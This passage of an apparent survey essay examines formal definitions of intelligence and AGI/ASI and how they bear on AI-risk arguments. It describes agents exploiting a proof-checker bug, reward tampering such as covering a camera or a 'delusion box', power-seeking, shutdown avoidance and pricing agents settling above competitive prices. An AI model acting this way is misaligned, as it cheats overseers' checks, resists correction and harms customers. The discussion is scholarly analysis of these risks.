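The word "benefit" reintroduces the goal, since nobody can say whether an agent benefits without deciding what is good for it. Chen also argues that a definition is less exact if its terms mean different things for people and machines. Chen's example is "memory", which we can add to a machine but not to a person. "Benefit" seems open to the same criticism. People benefit from food, money and health, but it is much less clear what a language model gains when it predicts correctly. A tester could settle this by assigning points, but the definition would then depend on a reward.

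### Generating examples of a concept

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, objects that Legg and Hutter's definition is hard to apply to programs that generate images or video, because they often have no clear environment, goal or reward. Ng instead defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept when given some. A system given a horse as an example of transport might come up with a car.

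To make this precise, let S be the set of examples and Ŝ the set that the system produces. A distinguisher, f, is a judge or a program that gives each item a number between 0 and 1. A scoring rule, σ, turns the numbers for a whole set into a single number, for instance by averaging them. The gap between the two sets is

Δ = the largest value of |σ(f(S)) − σ(f(Ŝ))| over all the distinguishers in use.

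The system is "ε-intelligent" with respect to the concept if Δ is no greater than a chosen tolerance, ε.

One of Ng's examples is ChatGPT producing pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Suppose one judge rates real Ghibli pictures 0.9 on average and the generated ones 0.8, a gap of 0.1. If a second judge, who is better at judging how hands are drawn, gives averages of 0.95 and 0.6, the gap rises to 0.35. Adding a judge can never make the gap smaller, so a system's measured intelligence depends on the judge who finds the largest gap. Ng acknowledges that judges have limits too, and can't verify a performance more precise than their margin of error.

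A serious flaw in this definition is that it gives copying a perfect score. If a system returns the examples it received, S and Ŝ are identical and the gap is zero, whatever distinguishers or scoring rule are used. A system that only copies is therefore perfectly intelligent with respect to any concept whose examples it can copy. Ng accepts that a system that relies on memory can count as intelligent, and that a system needn't be able to learn. But producing a car from a horse is impressive because the car is new, and the formula doesn't require novelty.

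The formula can also penalise a system for doing too well. If the examples are a beginner's chess games and one distinguisher rates the quality of play, a program that plays like a grandmaster will show a large gap. Ng considers the Turing test unsuitable for machines that far surpass people, and this distinguisher would have the same problem.

Ng calls Υ a "facet" of the new definition. To connect the two, we take the concept to be all behaviour that maximises expected reward in some environment, and use the reward signal as the distinguisher. This brings back the goal and the reward, and it covers only one environment at a time because Ng gives no weights for combining concepts into a single score. Intelligence is local on this account. Ng cites pigeons that learned in 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue with up to 95% accuracy, but can do little else that is useful in pathology.

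Ng says concepts become prominent because they are useful in some environment, and that human needs are one such environment. So the tester's interests determine the concept, and the distinguishers determine what counts as a good example of it. Ng outlines how such an evaluation would work but reports no measurements.

### Counting independent outputs

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, claims to measure the capacity behind goal-achievement "without requiring goals to be specified". The measure is called intelligence density:

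I(S) = log N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the number of bits needed to describe the system S, including its data, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does almost nothing to shorten the description of the other. Roughly, the density is high if a short program can do many different things.

Choi works through several simple systems. The figures below follow the paper's assumptions, with base-2 logarithms. (For the larger table the paper itself gives a density of 0.00005, but its own inputs give about 0.0002.)

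| System | Description in bits | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gate | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Multiplication table up to 10 × 10 | 700 | 6.6 | 0.009 |
| Multiplication table up to 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Multiplication rules, 10-digit numbers | 800 | 66 | 0.08 |
| Multiplication rules, 1,000-digit numbers | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

A logic gate has a higher density than a program that multiplies 10-digit numbers, so the density at any one size isn't a sensible ranking. Choi instead looks at how density changes as the numbers get longer. The tables grow and their density falls towards zero, while the rules stay the same length and their density rises without limit. Choi says that a system "knows" a domain, such as multiplication, if its number of independent outputs grows without limit while its description stays the same length.

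Choi's density measure gives a clear answer to Block's look-up table argument. Choi estimates that a table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation would have a density of about 10^−400. Under Choi's strict criterion for knowing, an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, even if it never makes a mistake, because longer numbers would require a bigger circuit.

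The density does not depend on whether the outputs are correct. Choi acknowledges this, and describes a system whose density grows while its answers are wrong as "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer". As a result, a program that only repeats its input can have a higher density than one that multiplies. Suppose the repeating program takes 50 bits. Given pairs of 1,000-digit numbers, it produces as many independent outputs as the multiplication rules do, so its density is about 133, compared with 8.3 for the rules. The repeating program also meets the formal condition for knowing.

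To exclude it, we have to say what the right output would have been. Choi does discuss correctness when considering whether a system performs a task, and makes it relative to a domain, such as arithmetic or chess, or to an evaluator if the domain has no exact answers. The count of outputs and the length of the description also depend on the domain. Choi considers this appropriate because intelligence is always intelligence about something. That is reasonable, but it means we need a standard of success before we can use the measure to distinguish a calculator from an echo.

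Choi considers Υ complementary to intelligence density. Υ measures how well an agent can find or adapt a method for each new environment, and density measures how much a fixed method can do within one domain. The paper argues that both the human brain and large language models are systems that know, but it doesn't measure their density. Choi leaves it to later experiments to measure the density of real systems and compare the results with people's judgements of intelligence.

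## Using the score to define AGI and superintelligence

Legg and Hutter's formula scores every agent on one scale, but it doesn't set the score at which a machine counts as generally intelligent or superintelligent. In 2026, fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Hutter, used the scale to define both terms in *From AGI to ASI*.

### From the median human to AIXI

In their usage, an AGI (artificial general intelligence) is about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. An ASI (artificial superintelligence) outperforms large groups of human experts on almost every task that people care about. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure, doesn't qualify because it is superhuman in only one field. AIXI has the highest possible Υ, which real machines can approach but never reach.

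*From AGI to ASI* makes the idea of an ASI more concrete by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. The technology is limited to that of 2010 because people could otherwise meet any standard by first building an ASI and having it solve the problem. The researchers also considered calling a machine an ASI once a large group of people could add nothing to its performance. They rejected this definition partly because it is even stricter, and partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Someone would still have to direct the machine towards results that people find worthwhile.

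If intelligence is a matter of degree, AGI and ASI are regions of one scale, and their exact boundaries matter less than the distance between them. The human level isn't a special point in the formula, which is a reason to doubt that progress must stop there. Some programs that approximate AIXI provably improve with more computing power, though they need a great deal of it. The theory therefore allows for machines far more intelligent than people, but it can't be used to predict whether or when anyone will build one.

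The definition of ASI doesn't quite fit the scale, though, because it includes speed, which Υ doesn't measure. A machine that took ten years to do what another did in one would have the same score.

The definition also covers only tasks that people care about, whereas Υ covers every computable environment and gives the simplest ones the most weight. Suppose the tasks people care about have a thousandth of the total weight, and an AGI averages 0.5 on them and an ASI 0.95. If the two perform equally well elsewhere, the ASI leads by 0.00045. An AGI that improved by 0.01 in a single 2-bit environment would gain 0.0025 and overtake the ASI. A difference between AGI and ASI that is enormous to us could therefore barely affect the score. *From AGI to ASI* assumes a significant difference in score, but in 2007 Legg and Hutter didn't know where even people would rank.

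### Why the use of the score "is not literal"

The DeepMind researchers avoid some of these difficulties by stating that their use of the score "is not literal". They use it to think about what happens as a test covers more kinds of task, not to grade actual systems.

They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with only the weights it assigns to possible environments, while the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text. It would be fairer to compare AIXI with the model's architecture and training procedure, counting performance over the whole learning period, or to give AIXI the model's training data before the test. Chollet makes a similar distinction between a learner and the skill program it produces.

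Even with the same data, AIXI may lose to a more specialised system on a particular benchmark. According to *From AGI to ASI*, it must eventually win as the set of benchmarks becomes broader and approaches the full score. Breadth alone is not enough, because AIXI has the highest average only under its own weights. Another system could still score higher on a very broad set of benchmarks with different weights.

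Someone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of present and future human interest, but many of AIXI's guarantees would no longer hold. If people cared only about the 3-bit environment in the left-right example, AIXI would still go left and score 0, while an agent that went right would score 1. A less drastic option is to keep every task but give more weight to those that interest people. An agent like AIXI could maximise the new average, but someone would have to choose the new weights and give them to the agent.

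Υ may rise smoothly with computing power for ideal algorithms, but real systems have uneven abilities. The researchers expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches the human median on most of the others. They also accept that agents with similar scores below the maximum may be good at very different things. For example, a perfect result in one 3-bit environment and a value of 0.5 in one 2-bit environment each add 0.125 to a score, so two agents could earn the same total without succeeding at any of the same tasks.

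### Levels and profiles

Other definitions keep some of the information that a single score discards. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues (again including Legg), has five levels. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the framework as separating depth (performance on specific tasks) from breadth (generality across tasks). AlphaFold has great depth and little breadth, so the framework distinguishes it from a system that is mediocre at everything, though the two might get the same score on Υ.

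*From AGI to ASI* takes its definition of AGI from the "Competent" level of this framework. Its definition of ASI resembles the top level, but requires a system to outperform large groups of experts instead of individual experts. Levels based on human performance are easier to test than Υ, but somebody still has to decide which tasks count.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It measures a profile of abilities based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. The paper scores ten areas from the theory, each worth up to 10 percentage points, using tests adapted from ones designed for people. The tasks include recalling the gist of a story and keeping to a musical beat.

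| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These figures show why a profile is useful, because the total score more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5 while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. They don't describe the models of late 2026.

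Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points towards AGI from those two areas, yet Reynolds doubts that something unable to retain new information can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that only a total of 100% counts as AGI, so such a system wouldn't qualify. The objection is stronger when the total is used to measure how close a system is to AGI. A system with full marks in nine areas would score 90% even if the tenth were harder than the other nine combined.

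*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the evidence supporting these tests comes from people, so it can't establish that the tests measure the same property in machines. The scale also stops at 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out the combined knowledge and skills of many experts, so their total score couldn't distinguish an AGI from an ASI.

### One scale or several

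Some researchers doubt that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* describes two opposing views, with many positions in between. Realists think intelligence is one general capacity that systems have to different degrees. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of agent and environment, and that a ranking across all of them is meaningless.

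Desert ants find their way home across featureless ground by tracking how far they have travelled and in which directions. This method would work very badly in a forest, with its obstacles and landmarks. Realists can say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty, in different ways. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a human description imposed on the ant, and that the two problems are different.

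Υ doesn't depend on everything realists believe. It scores only behaviour, so agents need not share a mechanism, and an ant can score well in deserts and badly in forests. But Υ adds rewards from different environments together, so reward in a desert must be comparable to reward in a forest. Pluralists are right to question this assumption. Their own view also has a problem, which the paper acknowledges. If every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes between them.

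In another paper, *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose avoiding this problem by evaluating AI systems for generality instead of intelligence. They define generality as expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is the same kind of quantity as Υ, but they leave the choice of weights open.

They then argue that this average isn't enough, because two systems with the same average may fail on very different tasks. They recommend also looking at how success changes with difficulty, and they propose 1/S as a direct measure of generality, where S is the spread of a system's successes along the difficulty scale. For a set of separate tasks, we can calculate S by taking each solved task's distance from the average difficulty of all the solved tasks, squaring these distances, adding them up and taking the square root. With ten tasks of difficulty 1 to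 10, the results look like this:

| Tasks solved | Average success | S | 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 50% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| All ten | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

The two systems that solve five tasks have the same average, but 1/S is higher for the one whose failures are predictable, which is useful to anyone deciding when to rely on a system. But as written, the formula gives the lowest generality to the system that solves everything. It can't replace the average because it measures how closely successes cluster, not how far they extend.

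Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that generality is the wrong goal. They argue that even people aren't general. In their view, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult.

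Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He holds that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims could be true, since Hassabis is describing a brain without those limits.

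Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition "Not Feasible" because no system with finite resources could be highly capable at all computable tasks. They cite the No Free Lunch theorem and argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. But Υ doesn't weight tasks equally, and an agent doesn't need separate energy for each task if the same method works on many. A scale can also be useful when nobody can reach the top of it, just as we can measure speed even though nobody can travel at the speed of light.

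The case for specialisation is stronger as engineering advice. AlphaFold made major progress by focusing on one scientific problem, and training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them. However, the paper allows that a general system might match a specialist by developing specialised parts internally. This makes the claim hard to test, because any successful general system could count as a collection of specialists.

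Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", the ability to learn to surpass people at anything they can do and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns. They don't define "utility", so a tester would have to choose the tasks, as with Chollet's definition.

### The charge of solipsism

A system can also do well on every task and still cause harm when others react to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) imagines a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. Every system does what its designers asked, but fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables.

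Trivedi and colleagues criticize mainstream AI research for assuming that the world doesn't react to an agent's policy, that conditions after release will match those in training, and that other agents are merely part of the environment to predict. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 article as one example. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. Once other people and programs adapt to the agent's policy π, this probability also depends on π. A "solipsistic" superintelligence is one whose developers don't allow for this dependence.

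Trivedi and colleagues are criticizing tests that stay the same whatever system takes them, not averaging itself. They argue that adding more such tasks won't help. They want tests in which the other participants adapt to the system, and say no existing method meets all their requirements.

*From AGI to ASI* replies that the computable tasks already include changing and cooperative environments, so maximising Υ wouldn't, in principle, produce a solipsistic superintelligence. The paper concedes in a footnote that avoiding one in practice is an important problem and will probably take more than high scores on a vast number of mostly static tasks. Joel Leibo co-wrote both this paper and the one it answers.

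The reply is correct about reactions to an agent's actions, because one of the environments in Υ could contain restaurants that learn from every phantom booking. But the formula tests all agents in the same environments, so it leaves out restaurants that studied a particular agent's program and prepared for it in advance.

A high score also doesn't require concern for anyone else, because Υ counts only the agent's own reward. Suppose two sellers' programs each earn 1 if they compete and 3 if they both keep prices high, which costs customers 10. In an environment where the other seller will follow its lead, an agent scores higher by steering both towards high prices. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society selects good outcomes over bad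 ones. A score for one agent's reward can't measure that process, no matter how many cooperative tasks it covers.

### Recognising a superintelligence

Nobody knows how to build a finite, practical test of general ability above the human level. Researchers can show that a chess program is superhuman by having it play people, but only at chess. A literal test of the DeepMind definition would need tens of thousands of experts for ten years. If we gave an ASI only everyday tasks, we might not recognise it as one.

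*From AGI to ASI* considers two remedies. Testers could generate new problems automatically, for example by having AI systems compete or set problems for one another. Or they could set an open-ended goal, such as general scientific progress, but then feedback would be sparse and evaluation would be slow.

Automatic marking can also go wrong. In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, so passing the checker was no longer good evidence of mathematical ability. Some agents pointed out the cheating and tried to alert the organisers.

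Even with an exact Υ score, we wouldn't know whether a machine could cure a particular disease or make fusion power work. Theory sets some limits. An ASI couldn't play provably perfect chess, for example, because there are far too many possible games to search. But this limit has little practical importance, since programs already play extremely well without an exhaustive search. It would be more useful to know how good a practical approximation could be, and for many problems the only way to find out may be to build one and run it.

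## Whether a high score implies dangerous optimisation

Knowing that a machine was superintelligent wouldn't settle whether it was dangerous. A well-known argument connects the two by treating intelligence as success at achieving goals:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A superintelligence would therefore be extremely good at achieving its goals.
3. A machine can have almost any goal, however intelligent it is.
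4. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.

If all four are true, a superintelligence whose goals conflicted with ours would probably take resources people need and resist attempts to stop it, and it would be very good at both.

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success at goals. Their measure, Υ, scores success at goals that the environment sets, so it takes further argument to conclude that a high-scoring machine would be good at achieving its own goals. No definition can establish which goals machines can have or what would help machines achieve them, because those questions are not about the meaning of a word.

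### Intelligence as optimisation power

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, scores a system by how small a target it hits. We rank every possible outcome by the system's own preferences and count those at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power in bits is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one).

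If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the system achieves its fourth choice, the result is in its top 4 of 1,024, or 1 in 256, which is 8 bits of optimisation. Achieving its first choice would have been 10 bits.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) call Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power is related to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, but the two can give quite different numbers. Suppose a lock has about a million codes, and one earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0.9. Finding the right code takes about 20 bits of optimisation power, but it adds only 0.1 to an agent's value in that environment. Yudkowsky's measure also covers one domain at a time, and he doesn't equate it with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

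To measure a system's optimisation power, we first have to know what it prefers. Yudkowsky asks how we could tell whether a mind had wanted the random-looking result of 30 coin tosses. If it had, getting exactly that result would take 30 bits of optimisation power. But specifying the result also takes about 30 bits, so the supposed goal explains no more than a record of the tosses would. He thinks we should call a system an optimiser only if doing so improves our predictions by more bits than it takes to describe the goal. This rule is useful for the argument about danger because it lets evidence count for or against the claim that a machine pursues a goal.

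Optimisation power is a poor guide to damage, however, because it doesn't measure effects outside the goal. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. It scores only about 1 bit, because half of all tosses would have satisfied the goal anyway.

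Another commenter describes the opposite case, a brilliant system on a disk that has sensors but no way to affect anything outside itself. It achieves nothing, so it has no optimisation power. A machine's effect on the world depends partly on what it has access to, even if its Υ is high.

### Rewards that someone else supplies

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model": "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them ..." (quoted in Müller and Cannon, 2021, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*). He compares the danger to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got what he asked for. Leaving something out of an ordinary goal is enough for this to go wrong.

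Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a company whose AI has learned a model of society too complicated for any person to follow. The chief executive, who can't check its reasoning, tells it to maximise profits. The AI then avoids harmful acts only if it predicts legal consequences that would reduce profits.

Υ fits the standard model closely because the environment supplies the objective as rewards. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system would be effective at getting rewards, including ones that people had specified badly, but much weaker evidence of what the system would do if it were given no rewards.

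Two agents can have almost exactly the same very high score, Υ, even though only one of them is likely to be dangerous. Suppose they behave identically except after a long run of rounds without reward, when one stays idle forever and the other gathers as much energy and material as it can. Because total reward is capped, rewards that come late enough add almost nothing to either score.

A high-scoring agent may also have a goal other than reward. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could collect reward throughout a test because it expected that a good result would give it access to a factory. Υ would measure how much reward the machine collected, but not its reason for collecting it.

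### Whether a machine can have any goal

*The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), introduced the term "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Legg and Hutter's meaning.

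In that sense, the thesis is hard to deny. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning to satisfy it. AIXI is a more formal example. If we change what we reward it for, its decision rule stays the same and it pursues the new goal with the same skill.

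Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, he claims only that the combinations are logically possible. He expects we could often predict a machine's goals from how people made it. For example, its designers might give it the goal they intended, or it might inherit human motives because they had copied a human brain.

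*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people overestimate the danger of superintelligence because they go from saying a hostile one is possible to saying it is likely. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on orthogonality alone. Bostrom's concern also rests on his claim that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values. But a goal that is easy to write down isn't necessarily one that developers would choose or that training would produce. The likelihood of a harmful goal depends on how people build the machine, and the machine's Υ score contains no information about that.

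### Resources and shutdown

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Even a machine that does not value its own survival would have a reason to survive if doing so let it achieve more of its goal.

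Even a modest goal may not limit a machine's demand for resources. Bostrom's example is a machine that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a mistake, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The first check adds 9 percentage points to the probability of success, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If the machine doesn't count checking as a loss, it always has a reason to check again. If it counts each check as a loss equal to half a percentage point, it stops after two. A small detail of how the machine values checking therefore determines whether the goal leads to unlimited demands.

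According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), mathematical work by Alex Turner and colleagues found that power-seeking statistically tends to be the best policy across many objectives. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a machine choose among 99 others. If each of the 100 outcomes is equally likely to rank highest under the machine's objective, staying on has a 99% chance of being the best choice.

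This count treats all goals as equally likely, much as the No Free Lunch theorem treats all problems equally. But developers don't pick goals at random, and they could train a machine to accept shutdown. Υ also includes environments that reward an agent for switching itself off, and an agent with a very high score would have to do well in many of them. Its skill at avoiding shutdown is therefore no evidence that it would avoid shutdown without a reason to.

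*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains an important element of truth but often fails to predict what an agent will do, because the agent's options often can't be ranked by power. A laboratory and a fleet of ships, for example, each help with goals that the other doesn't, so the general advantage of power gives no reason to expect a machine to choose one over the other. The thesis is more predictive when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

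Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical, and argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of the thesis don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument for existential risk. An agent that prefers slightly more money to slightly less is seeking resources, but it needn't try to disempower humanity.

Bostrom's own qualifications support the same conclusion. He makes his strongest claims about a superintelligence with no serious rivals and very advanced technology, which could expand into space using few resources. A machine without such technology may use up more resources than it gains by gathering them, and one with powerful competitors has to consider how they will react. The argument from convergence is therefore much stronger for a machine that is already far ahead of everyone else than for one that is merely very capable.

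*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes some small-scale experimental evidence from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Hiding agents learned to lock movable blocks in place as barriers, and seeking agents learned to get past them with ramps. Both sides learned to control objects because it was useful to them. This supports the general idea, but seizing a block in a simple game doesn't require a plan to gain power over people.

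*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues that power-seeking can also arise without an instrumental reason. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight situations has 3 bits of empowerment, and one whose actions all lead to the same situation has none. Self-AIXI is the version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and the paper reinterprets a term in Self-AIXI's equations as a bonus for empowerment. Partly to reduce its uncertainty, an agent with this bonus seeks situations that give it many options, even before it knows what those options are good for.

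The result makes power-seeking look like a normal part of learning for such an agent, which would be worrying in a machine that learned by acting in the real world. But Self-AIXI still converges to AIXI, so the bonus affects how the agent explores while it learns, not which policy it ends up with.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the case for existential risk from AI relies on two claims that use "intelligence" in different senses. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both claims but deny that the two can be combined into an argument for existential risk. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like ours but greater, to escape human control. They think the claim about goals is true only of instrumental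 intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They associate Legg and Hutter's definition with the instrumental kind.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a superintelligent version of a program that plays the board game Go. People who warn of existential risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But they don't expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. An ordinary Go program considers only the board, so it wouldn't consider robbing a bank. They argue that a program able to reason about the world beyond the game should also be able to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

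Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but points out that it would need a standard for comparing them. A paperclip maximiser that considered protecting ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each led to, and would usually keep the one it had.

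The paperclip maximiser could still change its goal in special cases. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy the maximiser, along with any paperclips it finds, unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

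Häggström says a superintelligence could consider any of the thoughts that AlphaGo+++ supposedly can't have, but would accept only those that were true. If "bad" meant "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone would not be bad as long as it didn't change the number of wins. So a machine could understand the claim that killing everyone is bad and still reject it.

This reply assumes that no other meaning of "bad" would motivate the machine. Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, but doesn't rule it out. It would lower the risk without removing it, since objective morality could require converting all matter, including human brains, into whatever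 produces the most pleasure.

AIXI seems to count against Müller and Cannon's claim that no single notion of intelligence is both wide enough to make a system dangerous and narrow enough to exclude reflection on goals. AIXI considers every computable environment, including those in which bribing an opponent earns reward or a certain switch ends all reward, so it isn't limited to moves within a board game. But its decision rule doesn't let it adopt a different goal, and Müller and Cannon say that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions.

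The example shows that a wide view of the world is compatible with a fixed goal, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires. But AIXI's goal is fixed because Hutter defined it that way, and whether the goals of real machines would stay fixed is partly an empirical question. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, and Häggström discusses the possibility that a machine's goals might change until they settled at one of several end points. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, so answering their objection matters less for safety than it seems.

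### Agents that control their own reward

Legg and Hutter noted in 2007 that their framework would become "meaningless" if an agent had complete control over its rewards. Partial control is also a problem. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn a total reward of 0.6 by cleaning a room, or 1 by covering the camera that detects dirt. Covering the camera has the higher value because the rewards define the goal in this environment. Someone who wanted a clean room would call this cheating, but the formula has no separate term for what people want.

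In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI that could use a "delusion box" to alter their own observations and rewards. A reward-maximising agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward. After that, it can lose reward only if something interferes with its program, so under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

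A machine that has deluded itself in this way no longer has any incentive to do the task people gave it. That might make it useless rather than harmful, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from taking the box away.

Hibbard argues that designers can prevent an agent from deluding itself by calculating its utility from its model of the world instead of from a signal it receives. The cleaning robot would then aim for a room that is clean according to its model, and covering the camera wouldn't make the room cleaner. A machine that learns its values from people could still cheat by making those people easier to satisfy. To prevent this, Hibbard would have the machine judge outcomes at one time using people's values from another time. In the example, a robot with the safer design would earn 0.6 instead of 1, so it would score lower for doing what its owners wanted.

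*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022), argues that reward tampering can lead to catastrophe. Its example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well: its reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

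Their argument depends on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unknown environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and weighs the benefits of learning against the costs.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the hypothesis that people want it to believe.
- It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
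- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win.

Suppose the agent has 100 rounds left and the box shows 0.6 in each, so behaving as intended earns 60. If the camera hypothesis is right, using the paper raises this to 100, a gain of 40. Suppose also that if the box hypothesis is right, the test wastes one round and loses 0.6. Because the possible loss is so much smaller than the possible gain, the agent expects to gain from the test whenever it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5%.

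Once the agent controls the reward signal, it has a reason to keep making that control more secure. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that it would then compete with people for resources such as energy and would probably win. The assumptions about planning and easy tests make tampering plausible, but whether catastrophe follows depends on what the agent can physically do. A system with few ways to act on the world might have reason to seize its reward but be unable to. The argument is conditional, which is useful because anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which assumption they reject.

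### Whether trained systems pursue reward

All these agents choose actions because they expect reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who had earlier helped prove the results on power-seeking, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning need not work like this. The training procedure uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If people reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations are probably about rubbish and bins. The robot need not represent the reward, and getting the reward button pressed may never become its goal.

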